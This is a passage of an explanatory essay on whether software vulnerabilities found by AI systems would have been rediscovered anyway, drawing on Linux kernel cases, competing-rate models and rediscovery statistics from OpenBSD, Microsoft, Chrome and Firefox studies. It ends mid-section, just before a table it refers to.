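# Would AI-found software vulnerabilities have been found anyway? What rediscovery statistics can show

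## What it means to ask whether a flaw would have been found anyway

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. Attackers look for vulnerabilities to break in, while software makers, security firms and independent researchers look for the same ones to fix them. Finding them used to take skilled people a long time, but AI systems now do it in bulk. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a small group of large American firms early access to one such system, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work on their own and open-source code. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, describes attackers and defenders as racing to find the same flaws, and says that finding a flaw is useful only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it.

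Whether a flaw would have been found anyway depends on what would have happened if the AI system had not found it, which nobody can observe. The system's counterfactual uplift is the difference between what happens with its discoveries and what would have happened without them. Counting discoveries does not measure this. Suppose a model finds a thousand flaws. If other defenders would have reported them all within the month, everyone has gained a few weeks. If nobody would have noticed the flaws before the software went out of use, its users have gained almost no safety, though an attacker with the same model would have gained a great deal.

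### The life of one vulnerability

Copy Fail, a vulnerability in the core of the Linux operating system (the kernel), makes a convenient case because most of its dates are public. They appear in the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), a security notice. In 2017 a change meant to speed the kernel up combined with other reasonable design decisions to leave a hole, through which an ordinary user of a machine could take full control of it. For almost nine years nobody reported the hole. It was a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of. (Usage varies. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study of a private stock of such flaws, a zero-day is any vulnerability without a public fix, so a flaw can remain one after its maker has heard about it.)

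Then Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, found the flaw with the help of AI-assisted analysis. The Linux security team received a private report on 23 March 2026. Maintainers committed a fix on 1 April, the flaw received its CVE (the public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability) on 22 April, and the public announcement came on 29 April. There is usually an embargo between a private report and an announcement, during which everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it private while maintainers prepare a fix.

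Within a day of the announcement, a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw, was on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack, according to Coopersmith's (2026) post to a security mailing list, *CVE-2026-31431*. The listing is not evidence that any attacker had found Copy Fail before Lee did, because by then anyone could copy the published method.

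Another Linux case from the same weeks shows how hard it can be to tell copying from independent discovery. Hyunwoo Kim privately reported two flaws, together called Dirty Frag, at the end of April. The embargo was to run until 12 May, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* (2026). On 7 May Kim sent the details to a private mailing list for Linux distributors. That same day, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), an unrelated third party published details of one of the flaws, so Kim published everything early. iTnews calls this parallel discovery in its headline. But a programmer who goes by the name SiCk, and who had published one of the versions in circulation, wrote in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026) that he had read the fix in the kernel's public source, recognised what it fixed, and worked backwards from it without contact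 with anyone inside the embargo.

If so, his version was not a rediscovery. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, use that word for two or more parties finding the same vulnerability independently. Someone who starts from the repair relies on an earlier find, so his success does not show that he would have found the flaw without it. Researchers who compile rediscovery statistics can seldom check whether a finder had such help. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, count a duplicate report as a rediscovery when a different person submits it. That is about the best one can do with a bug tracker, but a different person may still have had a hint.

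Flaws need not go through these stages in the same order as Copy Fail. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) proposed an early life-cycle model running from a flaw's birth to automated attacks, but warned that real cases do not always follow it neatly. The order also determines how much harm a flaw does. In *On the Desirability of Possible Histories*, CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates disclosures, rates a history as bad if attacks begin before the vendor knows of the flaw, and as very good if users install a fix before any attack.

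Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, reduces the possibilities to two. Either someone with no wish to exploit the flaw finds it first and tells the vendor, or an attacker finds it first and exploits it privately, perhaps with a few associates, until a defender notices. As a first approximation, he treats everything after the public announcement as identical in both cases. Early discovery by a defender then prevents only the damage from the private phase, if there would have been one.

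### Whether, how soon, and by whom

When people discuss the "uplift" from AI bug-finding, they usually conflate three questions: whether anyone else would have found the flaw, how soon, and whether an attacker would have found it before a defender did.

Atefi and colleagues list ways in which a report can be worth little even when the flaw is severe. The software maker's own staff might have found the flaw before any attacker, attackers might never have found it, or they might have found it only after the affected code was obsolete. The answer to "would it have been found anyway?" is yes in both the first and last cases, though a defender should feel quite differently about them.

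Rescorla works through the same possibilities from the finder's side. If the first researcher to discover a flaw says nothing, perhaps nobody finds it again, perhaps another defender does, or perhaps an attacker does. The silence does harm only in the last case. His calculation deliberately favours disclosure by assuming that every later finder is an attacker. This is a reasonable way to argue against a position, but it removes the question of whether a defender or an attacker would find the flaw first, which is most of what people now want to know about AI.

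In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) points out that both sides of the old dispute over when to publish flaws assumed that attackers were likely to find them independently. One side favoured publishing at once, and the other favoured waiting for a patch. Governments that keep flaws secret for espionage also have to consider whether others will find them. According to the Belfer Center's *Taking Stock* (2017), a government's decision to disclose a flaw depends in part on how likely another party is to rediscover it and use it maliciously.

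### A model with two competing rates

The simplest way to keep the three questions apart is to give each side a discovery rate, the chance per unit of time that it finds a flaw that is still hidden. Statisticians call this a hazard. Suppose attackers find a given flaw at rate *a* per year, and defenders other than the AI's user find it at rate *d*. Suppose also that both rates are constant and the two sides search independently.

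We can divide time into short steps of length Δt. In each step attackers find the flaw with probability *a*Δt and defenders with probability *d*Δt, so the flaw stays hidden through the step with probability 1 − (*a* + *d*)Δt. The probability that nobody has found the flaw after T years is the product of these probabilities over all the steps, which becomes exp(−(*a* + *d*)T) as the steps shrink. The mean wait until somebody finds the flaw is 1/(*a* + *d*). In whichever step that happens, the odds that attackers rather than defenders found it are *a* to *d*, so attackers find it first with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*).

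Take *a* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.08. Attackers come first in 20% of cases, the mean wait is 10 years, and the flaw has a 61% chance of staying hidden for five. (A minority of very long waits pulls the mean up. Half of such flaws come to light within about seven years.) These rates are invented, but varying them shows which answer depends on what:

| Attackers' rate *a* | Defenders' rate *d* | Attackers first | Mean wait | Still hidden after five years |
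|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 20% | 10 years | 61% |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 80% | 10 years | 61% |
| 0.08 | 0.32 | 20% | 2.5 years | 14% |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 50% | 6.25 years | 45% |

Swapping the two rates changes which side is likely to find the flaw first, but not how long the first find takes. Multiplying both rates by four shortens that time without changing either side's chance of being first. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reports the same result in a richer model, where flaws arrive in a queue and each side works through them. When AI speeds up attack and defence equally in that model, the number of open flaws settles into the same distribution as before, but everything happens faster. In the table's last row, only the attackers speed up, and their share of first finds rises from 20% to 50%.

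*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) uses the same fraction for a related problem, attacks on AI systems themselves. Two of its additions are useful here. First, it includes the time defenders take to repair the damage after attackers win. If that takes six months on average, a 20% chance of losing the race means 1.2 months of compromise per flaw, averaged over all flaws. Second, attackers choose how hard to search after looking at the defence. In the model, a strong enough combination of discovery and repair makes searching not worthwhile for attackers, but short of that point better defence can at first make them search harder. So *a* can change when *d* does and is not really a fixed property of the flaw.

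The assumption of constant rates is also a simplification. It implies that a flaw hidden for nine years is as likely to be found in the next year as one introduced last week. Atefi and colleagues found this roughly true for the browsers Chromium and Firefox, except that second reports of a flaw clustered in the few days after the initial report. They infer that there is a limited pool of easily found flaws and that others may stay hidden for a long time.

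*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models the same unevenness across a whole program. New discoveries per week fall as C·t^(−α), where C is roughly the initial rate and α measures how quickly the searcher runs out of flaws it is good at finding. For people in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reports, α was around 0.4. For simple fuzzers, programs that feed generated inputs to software to make it fail, it was between 2 and 4. When the elapsed time t grows tenfold, the people's weekly yield drops to about 40% of its earlier level and the fuzzer's to 1% or less. An AI system could improve on the people by being faster (a higher C) or more inventive (a lower α). Greater speed would mostly bring forward discoveries that others would have made anyway, whereas a more inventive system would keep finding flaws that others miss.

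Differences between flaws matter most for old ones. Suppose half of a program's flaws are easy to find, with a combined rate, *a* + *d*, of 0.19 a year, and the other half are hard to find, with a rate of 0.01, so the average is still 0.10. After nine years, most of the easy half is gone. A flaw that has survived that long, as Copy Fail nearly did, has an 83% probability of belonging to the hard half, and its expected rate is about 0.04 a year, well under half the average. This calculation assumes that people keep searching as they did before. If many of them get the same new tool at about the same time, the flaw could be much more likely to be found in the tenth year than its first nine years would suggest.

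### When an attacker runs the search

So far the AI's user has been a defender. With *a* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.08 as before, the chance that attackers find the flaw first within T = 5 years is *a*/(*a* + *d*) × (1 − exp(−(*a* + *d*)T)), which is 0.20 × 0.39, or about 8%. A defender whose AI finds the flaw today, and whose fix reaches every user, reduces that chance to zero, while an attacker whose AI finds it today raises the chance by 92 percentage points, to 100%.

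So at these rates, a defender who finds a flaw that nobody else would have found for a decade has done an impressive search but made people only slightly safer. If an attacker finds the same flaw, the discovery is almost entirely harmful to everyone else. If the flaw would have been found anyway, the defender's claim to have protected people is weaker, at least if other defenders would have found it, and the attacker's discovery is somewhat less worrying because the head start would have been short.

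How short depends on more than *d*. If defenders had to find the flaw by their own search, at 0.08 a year they would need 12.5 years on average. But attackers who use a flaw risk giving it away, and Rescorla expected widespread private use to come to light quickly. Bilge and Dumitraş, whose results Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, report, identified 18 flaws under attack before disclosure and found that the attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months, 312 days on average. (Attacks that never came to light are not among the 18, so the true average could be longer.)

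The same study also found that the volume of attacks on the flaws rose by up to five orders of magnitude once the flaws were public. Publishing a fix shows attackers where to look, and anyone slow to install it may be worse off than if the flaw had stayed hidden. The 8% is therefore the most that the defender's discovery can remove, before subtracting the harm done by publication.

Both sums also need a baseline. "Without the AI" can mean without this particular model or without any AI at all, and the rates differ because other people's AI tools are already part of *a* and *d*. Mosk says his estimates compare access to Claude Mythos Preview with access to the AI tools that other firms had, not with having no AI. Marginal risk, the risk that a system adds beyond what existing tools and people make possible, also depends on this choice of baseline.

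### Why nobody observes the two rates

Attackers do not file reports, so *a* is the harder rate to observe. Atefi and colleagues could identify 37 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited among 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, and 18 among 6,066 for Firefox. We also cannot simply extrapolate from outside researchers' reports, because the exploited flaws differed significantly from the ones those researchers reported, for instance in severity.

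Dates are scarce as well. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gathered the open evidence on 3,758 vulnerabilities with signs of exploitation. They could date the disclosure for 98% of them and a patch for 15.7%, but the private report to the vendor for none. They had discovery dates for 362, but all except one came from the Linux distributor Red Hat and recorded when Red Hat learned of the flaw. Most exploitation dates were the days on which a catalogue listed the flaw, and 1,041 of them fell on days when a catalogue was listing or importing a backlog.

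Defenders leave more traces, but *d* is hard to estimate from them. A second person can find a flaw only between the first report and the fix. For Copy Fail, 37 days passed between the private report and the announcement. If the combined rate was 0.10 a year, the chance of a second discovery in that time was 1%. At 1.0 a year, it was still only about 10%. The lack of a duplicate report for one flaw is therefore very weak evidence about whether others were close to finding it, and telling such rates apart requires data on hundreds of flaws. Flaws that nobody has found appear in no dataset. Mosk, who works with the entire public record of disclosures, notes that he observes neither how many flaws exist nor how many people have discovered in total.

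Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures. The older ones are duplicate reports in bug trackers and whether outsiders also find zero-days that someone has kept private. In 2026 researchers added trials in which a second tool or model searches the same code, counts of duplicate AI reports to open-source projects, and comparisons between firms with and without early access to a model.

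## OpenBSD and Microsoft, 2004 to 2006: does finding flaws use them up?

In 2004, Rescorla used a public database showing when people had reported new flaws to estimate how often people rediscover them. He inferred this from the pace of new reports, without counting any rediscoveries. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, fixing them shrinks the pool, so new reports should become rarer as the program ages. Two people searching a small pool will also often find the same flaw. If reports keep arriving at the same pace, the pool must be very large compared with the number of flaws already removed, and two searchers will seldom find the same one.

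He found little sign that finding flaws was using them up. He concluded that rediscovery is rare, that attackers would probably not have found most of the flaws researchers publish, and that publishing them may therefore mostly help attackers.

### When publishing a flaw pays

Rescorla turned his comparison of publishing and silence, in which every later finder is an attacker, into a formula by giving each phase of attack a cost. Publishing a flaw along with its fix costs C_pub, the damage to everyone who is slow to install the fix. Silence costs nothing if nobody finds the flaw again, and C_priv + C_pub if attackers do, where C_priv is the damage from their private phase. With *p* as the probability of rediscovery, publishing lowers the expected cost only if

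*p* × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

This condition is hard to meet. If the private phase does a quarter as much damage as the public one, *p* has to exceed 80%. If *p* is 10%, the private phase has to do more than nine times as much damage. The argument therefore depends heavily on *p*, and Rescorla needed a way to estimate it from records of first discoveries.

### How a depletion model works

He borrowed one from engineers who predict software failures. The Goel-Okumoto model starts with N flaws and gives each the same discovery rate *b*. The expected number of finds per year is *b* times the number of flaws still hidden. The expected number still hidden at time t is N·exp(−*b*t), so the expected total found by then is N(1 − exp(−*b*t)). This is the previous section's constant discovery rate, applied to N flaws. Fitting the model means finding the N and *b* whose curve best matches the reports.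 How steeply the reports fall off determines *b*, and the number of reports then determines N.

The difficulty is that small and large pools look alike at first. Here are the expected finds from a pool of 100 flaws with a half-life of 2.5 years (*b* = 0.277) and from a pool of 1,000 flaws that are each much harder to find (*b* = 0.0245):

| Year | Finds from a pool of 100 | Finds from a pool of 1,000 |
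|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 18 | 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 23 |
| 4 | 11 | 22 |
| 5 | 8 | 22 |

A count that averages 24 commonly varies by five in either direction, so even the second year's figures do little to distinguish the two pools, though the difference is clear by the fifth year. The difference matters for rediscovery because the chance that somebody finds a given hidden flaw within the next year is 24% in the first pool and 2.4% in the second.

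Yamada's S-shaped model adds a learning phase, in which searchers start slowly because they don't yet know the program. The expected number of flaws found by time t is N[1 − (1 + *b*t)exp(−*b*t)]. The number found per month starts at zero, peaks at t = 1/*b* and then declines much as in the simpler model.

Both models assume that the code changes only through fixes. If developers keep adding features, they also add flaws, so N is not fixed. Both models also assume steady search effort, because *b* depends on the searchers as much as on the flaws. If half the searchers stop looking, reports halve and the curve looks like depletion, even though the pool of flaws is unchanged. Similarly, an increase in searchers can hide real depletion.

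The second assumption is more worrying. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) analysed a decade of vulnerabilities and concluded that factors outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality does. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of people committing vulnerability fixes to Mozilla and to the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This could mean that more people find more flaws, or just that more flaws need more people to fix them. Either way, a fall in reports is ambiguous unless we also know how hard people were looking.

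### What the records showed

Rescorla used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, an index of vulnerabilities run by the American standards institute NIST. He kept programs with at least 20 listed flaws and known release dates, which left 1,391 flaws after he cleaned the data. He assumed each flaw was as old as the earliest version listed as affected.

He first looked at four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Neither a straight line nor a Goel-Okumoto curve showed a significant decline in any of them, and he could not fit the curve to the Windows NT data. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

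Pooling all 1,391 flaws did produce a downward curve, but he warned that much of it could be an artefact. His records covered flaws found from 1997 to 2002, so software released late in that period could contribute young flaws but not old ones. Taken at face value, the exponential curve implies that a flaw goes unfound for 48.6 months on average, a half-life of about 2.8 years. A second curve gives a half-life of about 2.3 years. He settled on about 2.5 years (though in one passage he writes three and a half) and regarded that as the fastest depletion the data could support. Depletion was slightly slower when he analysed only severe flaws.

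He worked through the costs for two cases. With no depletion, the pool is effectively infinite, *p* is close to zero, and publishing a flaw simply adds C_pub to the world's losses. With slow depletion, someone eventually finds every flaw, so *p* is 1 and publishing seems to win. But then the alternative to a cost now is a cost later, and people generally prefer later. If they discount future costs at rate *d* a year, we can write δ = −ln(1 − *d*). Averaged over an exponential wait with a mean of θ years, the present cost of keeping quiet is (C_priv + C_pub)/(1 + δθ). Publishing is then better only if

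C_priv > δθ × C_pub.

With θ at 48.6 months (4.05 years), the private phase has to cost at least 12% as much as the public phase at a 3% discount rate, and at least 52% as much at a 12% rate.

Rescorla thought that most of the damage from a flaw follows its publication, and he cited a mailing-list estimate that a flaw leaks about a month after attackers discover it. The attacks that Bilge and Dumitraş studied support him only in part. They had stayed private for far longer than a month, but they multiplied after disclosure.

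The argument is weakest where it infers the chance of rediscovery from the size of the pool, because this assumes that people find flaws in random order. If everyone finds them in the same order, the next searcher will soon find a flaw that an earlier one found but didn't report, however many others there are. Rescorla recognized this assumption and thought it approximately right, because different researchers probe different parts of a program. He also conceded that people may rediscover a few obvious flaws while a large remainder hardly shrinks. He limited his conclusion to the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw, and wrote that automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

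### Sixty more flaws in OpenBSD

Ozment thought that better data might give a different answer. People who report a flaw often test only the current version, so ICAT can make old flaws look young, and it omits many flaws from before late 1999. He turned to OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers prize security and keep every past version of the source code in public. That let him trace each flaw back to the day somebody wrote the faulty code. (He picked OpenBSD as a favourable case for depletion. If flaws don't run out where people hunt for them this eagerly, they probably don't run out elsewhere.)

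In the 30 months after OpenBSD 2.2 was released in December 1997, 39 flaws came to light that were already in that version. He fitted ten models to their monthly counts, and two passed. Yamada's S-shaped model implied that about 4 flaws were left, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. A binomial model, which allows fixes to introduce new flaws, implied about 11.

The binomial model only just passed, with a misfit score of 9.42 against the usual cut-off of 9.49, and a close variant failed with 9.72. The S-shaped model fitted comfortably, but it has finds peaking between seven and eight months after the release, which is odd because most of the code was already years old. Ozment suggested that OpenBSD's claims to be the most secure system in the industry had attracted searchers. If so, the rise in finds reflects more searching, and the later fall may reflect less. He also acknowledged, crediting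 Rescorla, that models without depletion might fit the same data.

A larger study soon showed that these estimates were far too low. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years from version 2.3, released in May 1998. They collected 140 flaws, 87 of which were already in that version. According to their table of fixes, developers repaired 27 of those 87 by about the middle of 2000, roughly where the earlier data stopped, and 60 afterwards. The 2005 models had predicted 4 or 11 more. The comparison isn't exact, since the later study starts one version later and draws on more databases, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 flaws.

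The longer record did show depletion, though it was slow. Reports of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the decline became statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. The median original flaw stayed hidden for 2.6 years, which is a minimum because the calculation leaves out flaws nobody had yet found. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models, and the one that fitted well implied that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42. Ozment added a note to his 2005 paper telling readers to use the new analysis instead, because depletion starts later and is slower than he had predicted.

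So a model can fit thirty months of data and still be badly wrong about what remains. Ozment had noted one way for this to happen: when someone invents a new technique for finding flaws, reports can spike, because people are now searching in places they could not search before. A model fitted to the old searchers estimates the pool that those searchers can reach. (The repeated AI searches of Firefox and curl in 2026, which come up later, bear on this.)

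Ozment and Schechter could not measure search effort either, so some of the decline may reflect waning interest in old code. They also counted some bundles of fixes as single flaws and warned that this could exaggerate the trend towards depletion.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 flaws, and added 1,630 flaws from nine years of Firefox. They report that the density of residual flaws fell in both programs, although new code was not necessarily more secure. Part of the fall comes from how they measure it. They count a flaw as residual on a given date if it was already in the code and was fixed later in the study. As the date approaches the end of the study, fewer such fixes remain to be counted, so the measure drops even if the software is no safer. This matters less for the early years, and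 the long OpenBSD record is still the best evidence that a carefully maintained program slowly runs out of flaws that its searchers can find.

### Fourteen flaws at Microsoft

Ozment also counted rediscoveries directly. In its security bulletins, Microsoft sometimes credits more than one person with reporting a flaw. The bulletins for 2002 to 2004 covered 288 flaws, of which 182 had at least one credited reporter. To rule out collaboration, Ozment checked the finders' own public reports or wrote to them. Of the 182 flaws, 14 had at least two independent finders, including two flaws that had three. The rediscovery rate was therefore 7.7%, and it was fairly stable, between 6.6% and 8.5% in each year.

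He considered this an undercount, if anything. Second finds show up only while Microsoft is working on a fix, which usually took less than three months and rarely more than seven. Microsoft may also have left some second finders out of its credits, and the count omits any attackers who found one of these flaws. However, Microsoft may have merged two similar flaws into one, which would make the count too high.

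He could date a second report for five of the fourteen. It came about 6, 9 and 45 days after the first in three cases, 15 months after in another, and roughly two years after in the last. Five cases are too few to fit a curve, but they show that a study covering only a short period would miss some rediscoveries.

Ozment offered five reasons why people find the same flaws:

- They use similar tools.
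- The part of a product that matters for security may be small, so everyone searches the same code.
- When someone discovers a new kind of flaw, others look for examples of it in popular products.
- A new kind of target can become fashionable. Between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries.
- A newly released product has obvious flaws that many users will run into.

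All five make the order of discovery less random. The first is the obvious worry when many people search with the same AI model.

Ozment wrote that his cases conclusively disproved the assumption that rediscovery is rare enough to neglect. They do rule out the no-depletion case, in which *p* is near zero, but it is less clear that they rule out slow depletion. With a mean wait of 48.6 months, the chance that someone finds a given flaw within three months is 1 − exp(−3/48.6), or 6%, which is not far from 7.7%. If we treat 7.7% as the chance over three months and extend it at a constant rate, the mean wait becomes about 3.1 years. The private phase then has to cost at least 10% to 40% as much as the public one for publishing to be worthwhile, instead of 12% to 52%. The change is modest, and whether publishing is worthwhile still depends on two costs that nobody had measured. Ozment later described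 his rediscovery cases in his dissertation as "strong anecdotal evidence".

The two results are also easier to reconcile if some flaws are easier to find than others. In the mixture from the previous section, half the flaws are easy, with a discovery rate of 0.19 a year, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.01, so the average rate is 0.10. But in a new program, 95% of the flaws that people find first are easy ones, so the average rate for a flaw somebody has just found is about 0.18. When difficulty varies, the chance of rediscovering a known flaw can therefore exceed the chance of discovering an average one, which Rescorla had treated as an upper bound. A program can have frequent rediscoveries among its easy flaws and still have a large pool of hard ones that hardly shrinks.

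### Sparse or dense

The same question came up again in 2014, after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. Americans were debating whether the National Security Agency should hoard such flaws or get them fixed. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, argued that the answer depends on how many flaws there are. If they are sparse, every fix improves security and may stop a foreign government that already knows the flaw from using it. If they are plentiful, the United States and China will mostly find different ones, so fixing one barely hinders anyone looking for another.

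The security researcher Geer (2014) argued in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* that removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six, but has no detectable value if there are six thousand. He believed flaws were scarce enough for the American government to buy them all, at ten times any competing bid, and publish them, which would empty everyone else's stockpile too. If flaws are dense, he noted, the plan would only raise costs for taxpayers and software makers. He added that flaws in machine-written code might change his analysis, though he couldn't say in which direction.

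Suppose all the flaws in a program are equally easy to find. An attacker holds five of them, and a defender finds one at random. If the program has 50 flaws, there is a 10% chance that the defender has found one of the attacker's. If it has 5,000, the chance is 0.1%. In the dense program, with 5,000 flaws, the defender can be almost certain that nobody else had found this flaw or soon would have, but fixing it protects almost nobody, because the attacker has plenty of others. In the sparse program, with 50, someone else is more likely to have found the flaw anyway, and fixing it does more good. So evidence that an AI system finds flaws nobody else would have found does not by itself show that a defender using it makes people safer. The dense program is the better place for an attacker to search, since defenders are unlikely to find and fix the same flaws by chance.

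Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested borrowing two methods that biologists use to count frogs in a pond. One, capture-recapture, uses the overlap between separate samples, and a later section applies it to a fuzzer and an AI agent. In the other, biologists remove the frogs they catch and see how much the next catch falls. Geer read the OpenBSD study as a case of this second method. If the first hunt yields n₁ and an equally long second hunt yields n₂, the original population is about n₁²/(n₁ − n₂). The OpenBSD study's figures of 58 for the first half and 28 for the second give about 112 flaws, compared with 129 from the fitted model. Using 38 for the second half, the top of its 95% interval, gives 168. These rough estimates, which again assume equal effort in both halves, put the total in the low hundreds rather than the thousands.

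That doesn't settle the matter for software in general. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argues that flaws are sparse in a well-searched product such as the Chrome browser, and fixing them helps, but that the total amount of code in the world is enormous and changes fast. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern deployed software always contains more undiscovered flaws. That could be true whether or not finding flaws uses them up, since it holds for a program with ten flaws left as well as one with ten thousand.

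Schneier also thought that flaws were plentiful but that some were easier to find than others, so when one person finds a flaw, someone else probably found it recently or soon will. His example was Heartbleed, which went unnoticed for two years until two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. People remember this case because the coincidence is striking, and it doesn't show how often rediscovery happens. Twelve years later, Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026) still listed how plentiful flaws are, and how easy they are to find, among the unknowns that will decide whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

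## Two estimates from 2017: duplicate reports in bug trackers and a private stock of zero-days

Ozment's Microsoft count rested on 14 rediscovered flaws. In 2017 two teams published much larger datasets. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris of Harvard's Belfer Center searched the records of four software projects for flaws that more than one party had reported, and estimated a rediscovery rate of 12.7%. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American policy research institute, studied zero-days that a private group had found and kept secret. They checked how many had since become public and estimated a collision rate of 5.7% a year.

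The teams counted different things, though many readers took their estimates as rival answers to one question. RAND's data also support a yearly figure more than twice the one it publicised.

### Counting second reports

A bug tracker is a software project's database of fault reports. If a new report describes a fault already on file, staff usually mark it as a duplicate and link it to the first. The Belfer Center team treated a flaw as rediscovered if a different party had sent in a duplicate, or if the project credited two parties with finding it independently. For example, an independent researcher reported one Chrome flaw on 3 February 2011, and a Microsoft employee reported it on 14 February. The team counted each rediscovered flaw once, no matter how many duplicates it had (the most they saw was eleven).

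They kept only flaws that the project had rated high or critical, because these matter most and have the best records. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, they also included flaws rated medium. For the browsers Chrome and Firefox, they left out flaws that existed only in test versions.

| Software | Years | Serious flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
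| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure depends heavily on how the project kept its records. Its list of past flaws didn't mark duplicates, so the researchers inferred them from the credits, treating "and" between two names as a collaboration and "&" as two independent finds. Heartbleed, probably the best-known rediscovery, isn't counted because the list credits only one of its finders. Someone connected with the project also told the researchers that open-source projects may fix a flaw within seven days, which leaves little time for a second report. With only 57 flaws, two rediscoveries are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 12%.

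Android has the highest rate, and several of its duplicates concern Stagefright, a group of flaws in its media software that became public in 2015. Such publicity draws other people to the same code, so their finds are only loosely independent, a problem the researchers acknowledge. People can also learn where to look by watching a well-known bug hunter publish several flaws in the same program.

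The count also has errors in both directions. People sometimes submit one flaw under several names to collect more rewards, which inflates the count. Companies often don't record flaws that their own staff find and fix, which lowers it. One outsider reported a Chrome flaw on 21 March 2012 and another reported it a week later. In April a Google employee commented that Google had found it too. If the second outsider hadn't reported the flaw, the dataset would have listed it as found once.

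Restricting the sample to serious flaws probably lowers the rate as well. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, told the researchers that 16.9% of the flaws in its most severe class had a second finder, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two classes.

### A fuzzer that reported the same flaw twice

The first version of the study, from July 2017, gave higher rates. Google tests Chrome with ClusterFuzz, a system of fuzzers that can file its own reports in the tracker with only a cursory human review. It sometimes reported the same flaw more than once, and the tracker labelled the later reports as duplicates. The Belfer Center researchers had counted these duplicates as rediscoveries, along with some cases in which one person reported a flaw twice.

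For the October revision, the team checked the marked duplicates by hand and kept only those in which two different parties had reported the flaw. One Chrome flaw had two duplicates from other people, but neither counted because one concerned unrelated software and nobody could reproduce the other. Some previously closed records had also become accessible. Together these changes lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each (Firefox went from 17.1% to 14.0%). The team kept its main conclusion, that rediscovery is more common than earlier work suggested, but dropped a thought experiment that had applied the rates to the stock of flaws held by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

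The revised count still includes flaws that both ClusterFuzz and an outsider found. Counting them seems right when asking whether a flaw would have been found anyway, since Google would have fixed them without the outsider's help. But Chrome's 10.8% then partly measures how well Google searches its own code. A small project with no system like ClusterFuzz could have a much lower rate for equally obvious flaws.

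Other studies have measured rediscovery in Chrome differently. In 2013, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner calculated a rate of 4.6% as a small part of a study on whether paying outsiders to report flaws is better value than hiring security staff. They had anecdotal evidence of a similar rate for Firefox. Atefi and colleagues, using data up to 2022, found a rate of 8.63% for stable releases of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. They included flaws of every severity but excluded those that affected both stable and test versions. Estimates for essentially the same browser therefore range from under 5% to almost 11%, depending on the years and flaws sampled.

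It also matters whether one counts flaws or reports. Chromium's tracker held about 18 duplicate reports for every 100 originals, more than twice the share of stable-release flaws with a second finder. One reason is that a single flaw can attract many duplicates. (The distinction comes up again with the duplicate AI reports of 2026.)

### How long the window stays open

The Belfer Center team describes its rates as the share of flaws rediscovered within a year. For Chrome, the share with a second report was 6.9% after one month, 9.5% after three and 10.2% after twelve. For Android, it was 13.9% after one month, 20.2% after three and 21.6% after six. Nearly all rediscovery appears to happen in the first few months.

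But the curve would flatten even if people kept finding the flaws at the same pace, because each fix ends the period in which a flaw can be rediscovered. Chrome's 10.8% is therefore the share of flaws that people rediscovered before the fix, which usually came long before the end of the year.

Atefi and colleagues give average patching times, which allow a rough correction. If a share *p* of flaws has a second finder within *w* years, and the discovery rate is constant, that rate is *r* = −ln(1 − *p*)/*w* per year. For stable Chromium releases, *p* is 0.0863 and *w* is 81 days, or 0.22 years, so *r* is about 0.41 per year. The last column below shows the same calculation for their other figures.

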